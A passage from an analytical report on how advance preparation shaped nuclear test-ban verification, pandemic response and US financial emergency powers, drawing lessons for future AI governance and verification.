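The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the US and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war and made both more willing to compromise. US and Soviet scientists had suggested using sealed automatic seismic stations, nicknamed "black boxes", to reduce the need for inspectors. By the end of January 1963, the US thought seven stations on Soviet territory might be enough, but the Soviets would accept only three.

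On 2 July 1963, Khrushchev offered to ban tests everywhere except underground. Negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July and agreed on a text within ten days. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the treaty on 5 August, and it took effect on 10 October (Office of Technology Assessment, *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties*, 1988), 100 days after Khrushchev's offer.

The negotiators could work so fast partly because they had a draft. In August 1962, the US and Britain had proposed a short partial ban on the same day as a comprehensive one, and the Moscow text was virtually identical to the partial ban. This is one of the clearest cases of an off-the-shelf agreement working as its advocates hope. The treaty was also simple, with five short articles and no inspectors or control organisation. Each country would rely on what it could observe from outside the other's territory.

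The treaty also allows an unusually close comparison, because the same leaders decided on several kinds of test at the same time. They banned atmospheric tests, which they could already monitor, and allowed underground tests, which they thought they could not. This fits the idea that having a tool ready changes what governments decide.

Two facts weaken the inference. First, the treaty banned tests in outer space even though an American panel had warned in 1962 that they would be difficult to detect. The first Vela satellites reached orbit only in October 1963. Second, underground tests caused far less fallout than atmospheric ones, so the public objected to them less, and they let weapons laboratories continue their work. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff made an extensive underground programme one of their conditions for supporting the treaty.

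### The method that came too late

Identifying explosions by the first movement of the ground worked poorly because background noise often hid that movement. Seismologists found a better method, which was to compare the size of an event's P-waves with that of its surface waves, which spread along the outside of the Earth. When an earthquake and an explosion produce P-waves of the same size, the earthquake's surface waves are, on average, more than six times as strong.

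As the new network improved the data, this test became routine. Lynn Sykes and colleagues later showed that 90% of events of magnitude 4.5 or more were too deep or too far out at sea to be suspicious. Comparing surface waves with P-waves identified all of the remaining 10%. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s monitoring had reached the standard the US had wanted in 1963. Reaching that standard took most of a decade from the start of Vela, whereas the Moscow treaty came less than a year after the missile crisis.

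They also conclude that the 170-post network discussed in Geneva, which nobody built, would have worked about ten times better than the US then required. Their calculation is persuasive about the instruments because they could compare the plan with networks that seismologists later ran. But American officials in 1963 had to rely on the estimates available to them, and experts who distrusted Soviet intentions had reason to be cautious about a method supported by so little data.

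### A limit that nobody could agree how to measure

The next agreement, the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of July 1974, limited US and Soviet underground tests to 150 kilotons. Explosions of that size were easy to detect and identify, but estimating their yield was "remarkably contentious", according to the conference paper *Seismic methods for verifying test ban treaties*.

The formulas for the two test sites show why. A 150-kiloton explosion in Kazakhstan would have a magnitude of about 6.1. Anyone who converted that magnitude with the Nevada formula would get about 470 kilotons and conclude that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty by a wide margin. American analysts had other data and did not simply apply the Nevada formula, but Evernden and Marsh (1987) argued in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* that failure to allow properly for geology had led to false accusations of cheating.

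The treaty remained unratified for 16 years. Earlier administrations had considered distant seismic measurements precise enough, but the Reagan administration did not, and wanted to measure explosions with a cable in a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from one end, and how fast the cable shortens indicates the yield. The change reflected a different judgement about what counted as adequate proof, since seismology had not become less precise. The Office of Technology Assessment said in 1988 that nobody can call a treaty verifiable without judging its benefits and deciding how much risk of cheating to accept.

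Soviet politics changed first. In 1986, under Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet Academy of Sciences let the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, set up three seismic stations around the test site in Kazakhstan. Soviet negotiators had resisted foreign monitoring on their territory for most of the previous three decades. The group gained access without a new kind of instrument because the Soviet leadership saw an advantage in openness and scientists on both sides could act quickly once they had permission.

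In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American scientists measured a Soviet explosion in Kazakhstan from close range, and Soviet scientists measured an American one in Nevada. Each side could compare its seismic estimates with a direct measurement and see how the other's inspections would work in practice. Negotiators then wrote detailed verification protocols, and on 25 September 1990 the US Senate unanimously consented to the 1974 treaty and a companion treaty from 1976, as van der Vink and Paine report. The experiment probably helped by giving both sides shared measurements in place of an argument about geology. But the Cold War was ending at the same time, so the experiment's separate effect is hard to estimate.

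### Preparing for a ban between negotiations

In 1976, the Geneva disarmament conference created the Group of Scientific Experts. Its members, who came from many countries, designed a system for sharing seismic data worldwide before any treaty required one. They tested it three times. In 1984, national centres exchanged basic measurements, such as the arrival times of waves. In 1991, they also exchanged full recordings. The third test, which began in 1995, was close to a working system, with stations sending data continuously to a prototype international centre near Washington.

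This is a better precedent than Vela for preparing without a political request. When negotiations on a comprehensive ban began in January 1994, the group had been working for 18 years. ARPA had also been spending much of its seismic budget on the prototype centre, according to the National Academies. Negotiators finished the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) in about two and a half years. They still had to settle many other questions, including inspections, but they did not have to invent a global monitoring system during the talks.

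The Geneva conference required consensus, and India blocked it over a political objection that the scientists' work could not overcome. The talks ended without agreement on 9 August 1996. Supporters took the treaty text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September, as IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026) recounts. President Clinton signed the treaty two weeks later, but the US Senate voted against ratification in 1999.

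### The treaty and its network today

The CTBT bans nuclear explosions of any size. Its International Monitoring System has 170 seismic stations, along with stations that detect underwater sound, very low-frequency sound in the air, and airborne radioactive material. Of 337 planned facilities, 307 are certified and operating, according to a statement republished by KNDC, Kazakhstan's national data centre.

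Tonga became the 179th state to ratify the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) in July 2026, according to *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026) by CTBTO, which runs the monitoring network. However, the treaty can enter into force only after 44 named states have ratified it, and nine of those ratifications are missing. The US and China have signed but not ratified. Russia had ratified, but its parliament voted in October 2023 to revoke its ratification. Robert Floyd, who heads CTBTO, called the decision "deeply regrettable" in *Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd* (2023).

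The network has nevertheless worked for decades without the treaty in force. *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (Floyd, 2026) reports that it detected all six of North Korea's declared tests between 2006 and 2017 and can generally detect explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. That is roughly 3% of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Detection did not stop North Korea, which has never signed the treaty, from testing, but it gave other governments a shared technical record on which to base their response.

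Smaller events remain a problem. In February 2026, the US accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test at its Lop Nor site on 22 June 2020, which China denied. Floyd explained that the network had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart, both far below the 500-tonne level. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, set out three possibilities: an explosion too small for the network to detect, a signal that analysts missed, or no test at all. The treaty provides for on-site inspections in such cases, but nobody can request one until the treaty enters into force.

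Latter's argument also still applies. The US alleges that China used decoupling to hide the 2020 explosion. *US says it conducted experiment* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that American scientists set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel on 30 September 2026 to improve detection of decoupled tests. A week later, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that the Trump administration was pressing China for mutual visits to nuclear sites, so even a good remote system has not removed the demand for access on the ground.

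Political support for the system is also under strain. In late 2025, the US and Russia threatened to resume nuclear testing, according to *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026). The monitoring network took decades to build and still needs its members to pay every year. *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reported in August that funding problems now threaten the monitoring.

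### Would an earlier start have changed the result?

The US began serious seismic research in 1959, instead of in 1954, when Bravo made testing a public issue. The best reason to think an earlier start would have mattered is that the Berkner panel already considered surface waves promising in January 1959. It conservatively estimated that they could identify at least 25% of earthquakes equivalent to five kilotons or more. If seismologists had developed this method by 1963, they could have explained most suspicious events without on-site inspections, and the difference between three inspections and eight would have mattered much less.

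But money could not have bought all the necessary data. Seismologists needed underground explosions to compare with earthquakes, and there had been none before the Rainier test. By 1963, a study of surface waves could draw on 35 explosions. According to Richards and Zavales, monitoring improved greatly in the years after the treaty, when seismologists had a steady supply of underground tests to observe. A full ban would have stopped these tests, which helped scientists learn how to verify such a ban. Researchers working on AI verification are better placed, because they can try out their methods on ordinary training runs.

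Even with better seismology, Kennedy would have faced military leaders who wanted to keep testing and a Senate that appeared to lack the votes for a comprehensive ban. Better monitoring would have helped, because doubts about verification were among the opponents' main arguments, but some opponents would have objected anyway. An earlier start would probably have made a comprehensive ban in 1963 more likely, but still not the expected result.

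The following decades are harder to reconcile with a strong version of the case for preparation. Monitoring met the 1963 American standard by the late 1960s, yet countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests in the three decades after the partial ban, about one a week. New disputes over evasion and yield caused some of the delay in reaching a full ban, but much of it came from governments that wanted new warheads and could not develop them without testing. Better monitoring removed one of their objections to a ban but did not reduce their desire for new warheads.

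Vela was useful even without a treaty. US intelligence agencies had a use for its results from the start, because the US wanted to know about foreign underground tests whether or not a treaty banned them. The seismograph network also mapped earthquakes worldwide in enough detail to support the theory of plate tectonics, which transformed the earth sciences in the 1960s. The National Academy of Sciences later credited Vela Uniform with driving and paying for much of the growth of American seismology. ARPA kept funding seismic research throughout the 1970s, although its yearly budget fell from $31 million in 1970 to $8 million in 1979 before recovering to $18 million by 1982. An AI counterpart to Vela would be a safer investment if it also had users who needed it without a treaty, such as companies that want to protect their models from theft.

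## Pandemic preparedness before and during COVID-19

When COVID-19 appeared in December 2019, the US and several other governments had been preparing for a pandemic for more than a decade. They had funded vaccine research, built reserve factories and stockpiled masks, and two American organisations had just scored every country's readiness. Some of these preparations helped save millions of lives and others failed, so the pandemic allows a comparison between kinds of preparation.

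The evidence mostly concerns lead times and costs, not politics. Governments needed no persuading to want a vaccine once large numbers of people were dying. An AI disaster might not create the same demand for a verification tool, since some governments could prefer to keep racing to develop AI.

### From a genome to a vaccine

On 10 January 2020, scientists published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19. Within 24 hours, a team from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and its partners had used it to design the protein for a vaccine. Within five days, they had begun producing doses for human trials with Moderna, a US biotechnology company. The first volunteer received a dose on 16 March, 66 days after the genome's publication, as Corbett, Edwards and colleagues (2020) report in *SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccine Design Enabled by Prototype Pathogen Preparedness*.

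Proving that mRNA vaccines worked took longer. Pfizer and BioNTech announced the first efficacy result for one on 9 November 2020, 304 days after the virus's genome was published, and Moderna followed a week later. In the final trial results, the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine was 95% effective and Moderna's was 94.1% effective, according to *mRNA vaccines against viral pathogens*. Clinical trials took up most of the 304 days, and earlier research could not replace them.

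The design took so little time because researchers had already solved the hardest part of it for another virus. Coronaviruses enter cells with a spike protein, which changes shape as it does so. A vaccine works better if it contains the protein in the shape it has before entry, but that shape is unstable. While studying the coronavirus that causes MERS, the researchers had found that replacing two of the protein's amino acids with proline, which is more rigid, held it in that shape. The stabilised MERS protein provoked a better immune response than the natural one, even at lower doses, and the same two changes stabilised the spikes of other coronaviruses. In January 2020, the team made these changes to the new virus's spike on a computer, without waiting for further experiments.

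The other component already available was mRNA, a molecule carrying instructions that the recipient's own cells use to make a protein. Corbett and colleagues estimate that a conventional protein vaccine typically takes more than a year to prepare for trials, while manufacturers can make a vaccine from genetic material in weeks.

The MERS work followed the "prototype pathogen" approach, in which researchers study one virus thoroughly so they can apply the results to its relatives. They need to have studied the family that the next pandemic virus comes from, but they don't have to predict the virus itself. Scientists had long expected a coronavirus pandemic. Another 24 virus families infect humans, and researchers would have been much less ready for a new virus from a family they had neglected.

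Vaccine projects also needed funding quickly. Governments and charities had launched the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) in 2017, with about $460 million, to develop vaccines that had little commercial market. On 23 January 2020, CEPI announced funding for three COVID-19 vaccine projects, including Moderna's. *The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) and the Partnerships* explains that CEPI later paid to expand manufacturing before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, a risk that companies seldom take themselves. An organisation founded in response to the outbreak would first have had to find donors and hire staff.

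### What the research had cost

The US government spent much less on mRNA vaccines before the pandemic than after it began. In *US public investment in development of mRNA covid-19 vaccines*, Lalani, Nagar and colleagues (2023) searched federal records for funding directly related to four inventions: the fatty particles that carry mRNA into cells, chemically modified mRNA that provokes less inflammation, the stabilised spike protein, and the technology for using mRNA as a human vaccine.

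"US Public Investment in Development of mRNA COVID-19 Vaccines" reports that the US government spent $337 million, in 2022 dollars, on developing the technology from 1985 to 2019. NIH provided $116 million and the Department of Defense $72 million. The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which funds vaccines and drugs for emergencies, gave Moderna the other $148 million for a Zika vaccine. Between January 2020 and March 2022, the government spent almost $32 billion more, over 90% of it to buy doses.

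The $337 million understates the cost of being ready. It leaves out 603 NIH grants, worth $5.9 billion over the whole period, that were only indirectly connected to the vaccines. It also excludes private investment and the Canadian government's support for research on the fatty particles. Above all, it counts only work that contributed to successful vaccines. Nobody in 1985 could have picked the right grants, so a government that wanted the same chance of success would have had to fund many projects that led nowhere.

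*Nurturing Deep Tech to Solve Social Problems* (Okuyama, 2022) contrasts BioNTech and Moderna with a Japanese company that did not develop an mRNA vaccine quickly. The two successful companies had spent years on research and clinical trials for other diseases, though Okuyama also credits government support during the pandemic. One company is weak evidence that the earlier work mattered, but the dates also support that conclusion, because no team could have discovered and tested a way to stabilise a coronavirus spike in 24 hours.

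### A trial network already at work

Doctors also needed to know which existing drugs helped COVID-19 patients. In Britain, a trial called RECOVERY randomly assigned hospital patients to usual care alone or to usual care plus one of several drugs. Its leaders wrote the protocol on 10 March 2020, submitted it for ethics approval on 13 March, and enrolled the first patient on 19 March, as The BMJ's *RECOVERY trial* recounts. By 8 June, 11,303 patients had joined at 176 hospitals, according to *Improving patient recruitment to randomised trials can be cost-effective*.

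On 5 June, the trial's leaders reported that hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that several public figures had promoted, did not help. On 16 June, 158 days after the genome's publication, they announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among the sickest patients by up to a third. Britain's main public research funders had jointly invested £2.1 million in the trial, according to UKRI's *two years on the covid 19 treatment that saved millions*.

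That sum would not have paid for a research network across 176 hospitals, but Britain already had one, developed under a 2006 strategy to build medical research into the National Health Service. *Saving millions of lives but some resources squandered* attributes RECOVERY's speed largely to these networks, their staff and their decision-making arrangements. The hospitals were already running trials on other diseases when the pandemic began.

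After the 2009 influenza pandemic, Britain also funded a set of influenza studies in advance and kept them on standby (Simpson, Beever and Challen, 2019, *The UK's pandemic influenza research portfolio*). Some studies during that pandemic had produced results too late to affect much patient care, because researchers first had to apply for money and set the studies up. RECOVERY, however, was a new trial. It needed the existing network, but its leaders were able to write the protocol in a day.

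Britain's medicines regulator also changed its procedures, cutting approval times for COVID-19 trials from 60–90 days to 6–10 days, The BMJ reported. Governments can shorten some lead times this way once they consider a matter urgent. They can do much less to speed up building equipment or training people, so the case for funding those tasks early is stronger.

### Did high-scoring countries do better?

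In October 2019, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the Global Health Security (GHS) Index, which scored 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. The United States ranked first, but it later recorded more than a million COVID-19 deaths and a higher death rate than most other rich countries.

Early studies suggested that the US was part of a wider pattern. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* compared countries' deaths per million in the first half of 2020 with their scores on the GHS Index and the Joint External Evaluation, an assessment that countries carry out with outside experts. Countries with better scores tended to report more deaths per person, though the correlations were modest, at 0.31 and 0.37 respectively. Most published tests of the GHS Index reached similarly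 unfavourable conclusions, according to *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*.

One explanation is that well-prepared countries count their dead more completely. Suppose one country has 100 deaths per 100,000 people and records 90 of them, while another has 200 and records 40. The first country's true death rate is half the second's, but its reported rate is more than twice as high. Age also distorts the comparison, because COVID-19 is far more dangerous to old people and high-scoring countries tend to have older populations.

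*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* corrected for both problems and allowed for differences in national income. Its results for the first 300 days after each country's first reported case show how much the corrections matter. A ratio below 1 means that countries with a 10% higher score had fewer deaths.

| Death rate used | Ratio for a 10% higher GHS score | Uncertainty interval |
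|---|---|---|
| As reported | 1.03 | 0.93 to 1.14 |
| Corrected for under-reporting | 0.93 | 0.83 to 1.04 |
| Corrected for under-reporting and age | 0.90 | 0.81 to 1.00 |

After both corrections, a 10% higher score was associated with about 10% fewer deaths, although the interval barely excluded a ratio above 1. The association was stronger in the first 100 days, when the ratio was 0.84.

A study's result also depends on when its data end. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared scores with death rates in major European Union countries and the United Kingdom. Early in the pandemic, the correlation was 0.52, meaning that higher-scoring countries tended to have higher death rates. The correlation had disappeared by the end of 2020 and was −0.55 by July 2021. Early studies may have measured where the virus arrived first more than how well countries dealt with it.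 By mid-2021, some countries had also vaccinated much faster than others.

The later studies suggest that the index is better than its early critics thought, but they don't show that the capacities it measures caused the lower death rates. Countries with high scores may differ in other ways that reduced deaths, such as greater public trust in official advice. An average across many countries is also a poor guide to any one of them. The index could not predict how well American leaders would use the laboratories, plans and agencies it recorded in the US.

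Anyone who scores countries on AI safety will face the same problem with under-reporting. A government that requires companies to disclose incidents will record more of them than one that doesn't, and may look less safe for that reason alone.

### Masks and factories kept in reserve

The US also had a physical reserve, the Strategic National Stockpile, which released most of its N95 respirators during the 2009 influenza pandemic. The government never fully replaced them because money was limited and the stockpile's managers gave priority to drugs and vaccines that hospitals could not buy on the open market. By March 2020, about 12 million usable respirators remained, a tiny fraction of what officials expected a severe pandemic to require.

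The reserve vaccine factories had more funding. The 2009 vaccine had arrived only after influenza had spread widely, so in 2012 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) signed contracts for three sites, in Maryland, North Carolina and Texas. The sites were supposed to help companies develop emergency medicines in normal times and make large amounts of vaccine in a pandemic. Each contract required capacity to produce at least 50 million finished doses of influenza vaccine within four months.

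*Public Health Preparedness* (2023), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, explains what went wrong. The government spent about $400 million setting up the three sites, and their operators added about $205 million. Keeping a single facility ready costs another $30 million to $60 million a year, according to officials from BARDA and one of the sites. Before COVID-19, BARDA gave the three sites work worth only about $4 million a year in total, and one site received no orders.

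BARDA had hoped drug companies would provide the rest of the work, but few were interested. They feared the government would push them out in an emergency, and the sites had no record of making approved products. When officials from BARDA and the Department of Defense reviewed the programme in 2018, two sites were using none of their available capacity and the third was using 7%. One of the three left the programme that year.

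The lack of money also discouraged BARDA from finding out whether the sites were ready. If it had officially declared a site ready to provide its regular services, it would have owed fees for keeping it that way, so it avoided making the declaration. It also found a site's abilities hard to judge when the site was not making anything.

In 2020 and 2021, BARDA spent about $779 million to reserve capacity at the two remaining sites. At the officials' rates, keeping both ready for the previous five years would have cost $300 million to $600 million. That money could have paid for experienced workers and tested quality controls, though it would not have replaced all of the emergency spending. Instead, the sites had to create their quality systems during the pandemic, and neither could reliably make vaccine on the scale the programme had promised.

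The worst failure was at Emergent BioSolutions' Baltimore plant. *The Coronavirus Vaccine Manufacturing Failures of Emergent BioSolutions* (2022), a staff report for the House of Representatives' Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, traces how it happened. In April 2020, BARDA found evidence that the plant did not meet manufacturing standards, and Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspectors found that it had not trained workers for their tasks. HHS still gave Emergent a $628 million contract the next month. In June, the executive in charge of manufacturing told a colleague that "room to improve is a huge understatement".

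Emergent then hired many temporary workers with little or no pharmaceutical experience. It made vaccines for both AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson in the same plant, and in March 2021 it told HHS that it had contaminated millions of doses. Production stopped from April to July, and HHS ended the contract in November. By August 2022, the number of doses that had to be thrown away had reached 525 million, according to the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis. The FDA did release more than 180 million doses made before the shutdown.

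Lack of practice explains only part of this. Just before an FDA visit in February 2021, Emergent employees removed tags that marked vaccine containers as having possible quality problems. An outside consultant wrote that they did so "to avoid drawing attention". More regular orders would have given BARDA more to inspect and Emergent's staff more experience, but might not have stopped them from hiding problems.

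### Readiness after the pandemic

The US government later cut mRNA research despite its success. In August 2025, HHS announced that it would end 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. argued that these vaccines did not protect well enough against respiratory infections such as COVID-19 and influenza. Earlier that year, HHS had also cancelled support for Moderna's vaccine against influenza strains that could cause a pandemic.

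The 22 projects were worth more than all the directly related research that Lalani and colleagues counted from the 35 years before COVID-19. Cancelling a contract leaves published findings intact, but it can break up research teams and stop trials before they produce an answer. Chandrabhatla, Narahari and colleagues (2026), in *National Institutes of Health Funding for RNA Vaccine Research*, warned that growing scrutiny of such funding could threaten decades of progress. Using a technology in a crisis can also create new opposition to it, as the dispute over mRNA vaccines shows. AI governance tools could become similarly controversial if a government used them to impose an unpopular rule.

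International preparation has moved slowly. Member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) agreed in December 2021 to negotiate a pandemic treaty. They adopted the legally binding Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, more than five years after the outbreak. Countries still can't sign it because they have not finished an annex on sharing pathogens and benefits. The annex would have countries quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, and would promise fair access to the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments.

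The member states aimed to adopt the annex in May 2026. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), published in November, gives May 2027 as the new target. In September, negotiators were still debating what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential, what countries must do when they detect one, and which laboratories and databases should take part. Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026) reported that some delegations saw "no reason for Parties to rush".

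This is roughly what one would expect if policy windows close as a crisis fades. Negotiators finished the 1963 partial test ban much faster, partly because they already had a draft. But a draft pandemic treaty written in 2018 would not have resolved the disagreement between countries that want fast access to pathogens and countries that want a guaranteed share of the vaccines. Having a text ready saves drafting time but helps much less when the parties disagree about who should get what.

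### Research, exercised capacity and paper plans

The MERS research was useful in 2020 because its main result also applied to a virus that nobody had seen when the research was done. It needed no factory on standby and cost little compared with the doses that governments later bought. AI governance similarly needs methods that work under several possible rules, since nobody knows which rule governments will eventually want. A reliable way to confirm what a data centre has computed might support a limit on training, a limit on inference or a ban on particular experiments. Even with the earlier research, the vaccines needed large trials, factories and billions of dollars, and an AI verification method would still need equipment and inspectors.

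Factories and inspectors are harder to keep ready, because people lose skills they don't use. British hospitals could start RECOVERY in days because they ran trials every year. The American reserve plants had buildings and equipment but almost no work. BARDA's replacement programme tries to correct this by relying more on established manufacturers, whose commercial business keeps their staff in practice. *Strategic and Technical Considerations in Manufacturing Viral Vector Vaccines* reports that the programme also includes regular exercises to find weaknesses in production. But officials from one of the original sites told GAO that without regular orders the new programme would be more of an "on-paper" exercise.

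Plans and scores cost much less than factories, but they are easy to mistake for the ability to act. *Impact of pre-COVID-19 epidemic preparedness on the trajectory of the pandemic* shows that exercising response plans counts for only 13.7% of a country's response score in the GHS Index, and response is one of six categories. An AI inspectorate that existed mainly in a law and a budget could score well on a similar index. If its inspectors had no data centres to visit until a treaty took effect, they would be in much the same position as the staff in Baltimore. Giving them routine work under domestic law, such as checking how companies secure their models, would keep them in practice and reveal problems before a crisis.

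## Emergency powers and backstops in finance

A legal power to lend money costs almost nothing to maintain, unlike a reserve factory, whose workers lose their skills when it has no orders. Finance is a good place to look for the effect of early preparation because American officials have entered some financial crises with powers that Congress had granted years or decades before, and others without them.

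The basic tool is a backstop, a standing promise or power to lend or guarantee when private funding stops. Banks need one because they owe depositors cash on demand but have lent most of the money out for months or years. If enough depositors ask for cash at the same time, even a sound bank can fail, so anyone who expects a run has a reason to withdraw first. A lender with enough money removes that reason. If people believe in the backstop, it may stop a run before anyone has to lend.

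### Emergency currency in 1914

The US had no central bank during the Panic of 1907, and the banker J.P. Morgan organised a private rescue. Congress responded with the Aldrich-Vreeland Act of May 1908. At the time, commercial banks issued much of the country's paper money and had to back it with US government bonds. The Act let them issue extra notes in an emergency against other assets, such as short-term business loans and municipal bonds. A higher tax on these notes than on ordinary notes gave banks a reason to retire them quickly.

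The law also required a reserve of printed notes. Lofthus's *Protocols for Handling the Issuance and Redemption of Aldrich-Vreeland Emergency Currency* reports that the government printed $500 million of them in fiscal year 1909 so that every issuing bank would have a supply. For six years, no bank drew emergency currency. The Act was due to expire on 30 June 1914, but in December 1913 Congress extended it by a year because lawmakers expected the new Federal Reserve System to start slowly. War broke out in Europe four weeks after the original expiry date, and the Federal Reserve Banks did not open until November.

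European investors were selling American securities for gold, and the Treasury feared that Americans would rush to withdraw cash as they had in 1907. The Treasury issued the first emergency notes on 4 August. By February 1915, it had issued $386 million, with up to $363 million outstanding at once, which increased the supply of bank-issued notes by about half. Banks had retired nearly all of the emergency currency by July.

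Much of the stockpile was for the wrong banks. It included notes for 6,219 banks that never asked for emergency currency, while the big city banks ran short and the government had to print about $300 million in rush orders. Congress also had to amend the law on 4 August to lower the tax and, according to *Emergency Measures Of 1914*, to let the Treasury admit sound national banks regardless of how many ordinary notes they had outstanding. The government could make these corrections quickly because it already had the legal mechanism, the printing plates and enough notes to start with.

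*The Great Financial Crisis of 1914* (Silber, 2007) reports that the money supply shrank at an annual rate of 11.6% in the last three months of 1907 but grew at 9.8% between August and October 1914. The Act does not account for all of the difference, since Treasury Secretary William McAdoo also had the New York Stock Exchange close for more than four months.

An episode from the previous year gives more direct evidence. On the evening of 11 June 1913, McAdoo announced that the Treasury would issue emergency currency to any bank that qualified. Railroad shares rose more than 2.5% the next day, their largest gain in the first half of the year, yet no bank applied. The rise suggests that investors valued the promise itself, though one day's share prices can't show that McAdoo prevented a panic.

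Congress let this law expire in 1915 because the Federal Reserve was supposed to replace it. Milton Friedman, whose remark about ideas "lying around" has become a motto for early preparation, and Anna Schwartz later suggested that emergency currency would have worked equally well against the banking crisis of late 1930. Silber finds this plausible, partly because the Act let each bank decide when to draw notes, whereas the Federal Reserve had discretion over lending and used it inconsistently.

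### A lending power from 1932

Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act allows the Federal Reserve to lend outside the banking system in "unusual and exigent circumstances". *The Political Origins of Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act* (Sastry, 2018) shows how quickly Congress created this power. On 9 July 1932, Charles Hamlin of the Federal Reserve Board phoned Senator Carter Glass with the idea. Congress had passed it by 16 July, although the other Board members objected to the haste. The text closely resembled an emergency clause that Congress had passed that February. Legislators can therefore write an important emergency power in a week, at least when they have a model to work from and an agency to give it to.

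The Fed lent only about $1.5 million under this power in the 1930s. *The Legal Authorities Framing the Government's Response* (Alvarez, Baxter and Hoyt, 2018), written by the chief lawyers of the Fed, the New York Fed and the Treasury during the 2008 crisis, lists a vegetable farmer and a typewriter manufacturer among the borrowers. The Fed then didn't use the power for more than seven decades, but Congress kept updating the law. In 1991, in response to the 1987 stock market crash, Congress removed wording that had prevented loans to securities firms. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, it allowed the Board to approve a loan with fewer than the usual five votes if some members were unavailable and all the others agreed.

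On 14 March 2008, the investment bank Bear Stearns needed money to get through the day. The seven-seat Federal Reserve Board had two vacancies, and one of its five members was travelling and could not be reached. The other four voted to lend, relying on the 2001 change. By late 2008, the Fed's loans under Section 13(3) had passed $700 billion. The Fed used the power again in 2020, when the COVID-19 pandemic disrupted credit markets.

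The Fed's old emergency lending power did not cover every case. Fed lawyers concluded that it allowed only loans the Fed reasonably expected to recover in full, so the Fed could not use it to put capital into a failing firm. In their view, the investment bank Lehman Brothers lacked enough good collateral for the support it needed, and it filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. The next day, the Fed agreed to lend to the insurer AIG, which had valuable subsidiaries to pledge as collateral.

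Swagel (2009), a senior Treasury economist when Lehman failed, thought the Fed could in principle have lent against Lehman's unpledged assets. That would not have saved the firm, but it might have allowed a more orderly collapse. Alvarez and his co-authors are defending their own offices' advice, so their reading of the law may not be the only reasonable one.

### The Exchange Stabilization Fund

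The Treasury controlled one pool of emergency money that it could use without a new vote in Congress, the Exchange Stabilization Fund, which was created in 1934 to stabilise the value of the dollar. In 1995, after Mexico's currency collapsed and Congress was reluctant to approve loan guarantees, President Clinton used the fund to offer Mexico up to $20 billion.

In September 2008, Lehman's failure caused losses at a large money market fund. These funds hold short-term debt, and many investors had considered them as safe as bank deposits. Investors withdrew about $200 billion from them between 5 and 19 September. On 19 September, the Treasury announced that it would guarantee participating funds for a fee, using the Exchange Stabilization Fund to back the guarantee. Its lawyers argued that a run on money market funds could weaken the dollar.

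The Exchange Stabilization Fund had only about $50 billion, while money market funds held well over $2 trillion, so it could not have paid for a general collapse. The run stopped anyway, but the Fed announced loans to support the same market that day, so the effect of the guarantee alone is uncertain. Still, a broadly worded power had proved useful in a market that did not exist when Congress created the power. For this reason, Alvarez and colleagues recommend drafting emergency powers broadly.

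### The "Break the Glass" memo

In March and April 2008, Treasury officials planned for a crisis they had no legal power to handle. Swagel and Neel Kashkari wrote a memo with four options: buy banks' bad mortgage assets, insure those assets, buy shares in the banks, or refinance risky mortgages with a government guarantee. They envisioned a $500 billion fund. In April, they and Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson took the plan to Fed chairman Ben Bernanke, according to Bank Director's *Break the Glass*.

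They did not ask Congress for the money. The economy was still growing, and Swagel considered approval unimaginable until Paulson and Bernanke could say that the financial system was on the verge of collapse. Jester, Nason and Norton (2018), who worked on the rescue at the Treasury, recall a second concern in *Bank Capital, Phase 1*, that a failed request might itself set off the collapse.

The April memo was a list of options, while the three-page proposal that the Treasury sent to Congress on 20 September was draft legislation. Officials had worked out the plan that week, partly on a Thursday morning conference call that the Los Angeles Times' *Suddenly, those bailout buckets looked too small* describes. Swagel confirms that they already knew the options from their work in the spring. A popular account confuses the memo with the draft legislation, and holds that a three-page proposal written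 months earlier set the terms of the rescue law.

Congress also changed the terms set out in the three pages, which would have provided $700 billion to buy mortgage-related assets and barred courts from reviewing the Treasury Secretary's decisions. It added a special inspector general, an oversight panel and, as the legal publisher CCH notes, limits on executive pay. The House of Representatives still rejected the bill on 29 September, and the S&P 500 share index fell nearly 9% that day. On 3 October, Congress passed a revised version, which created the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP).

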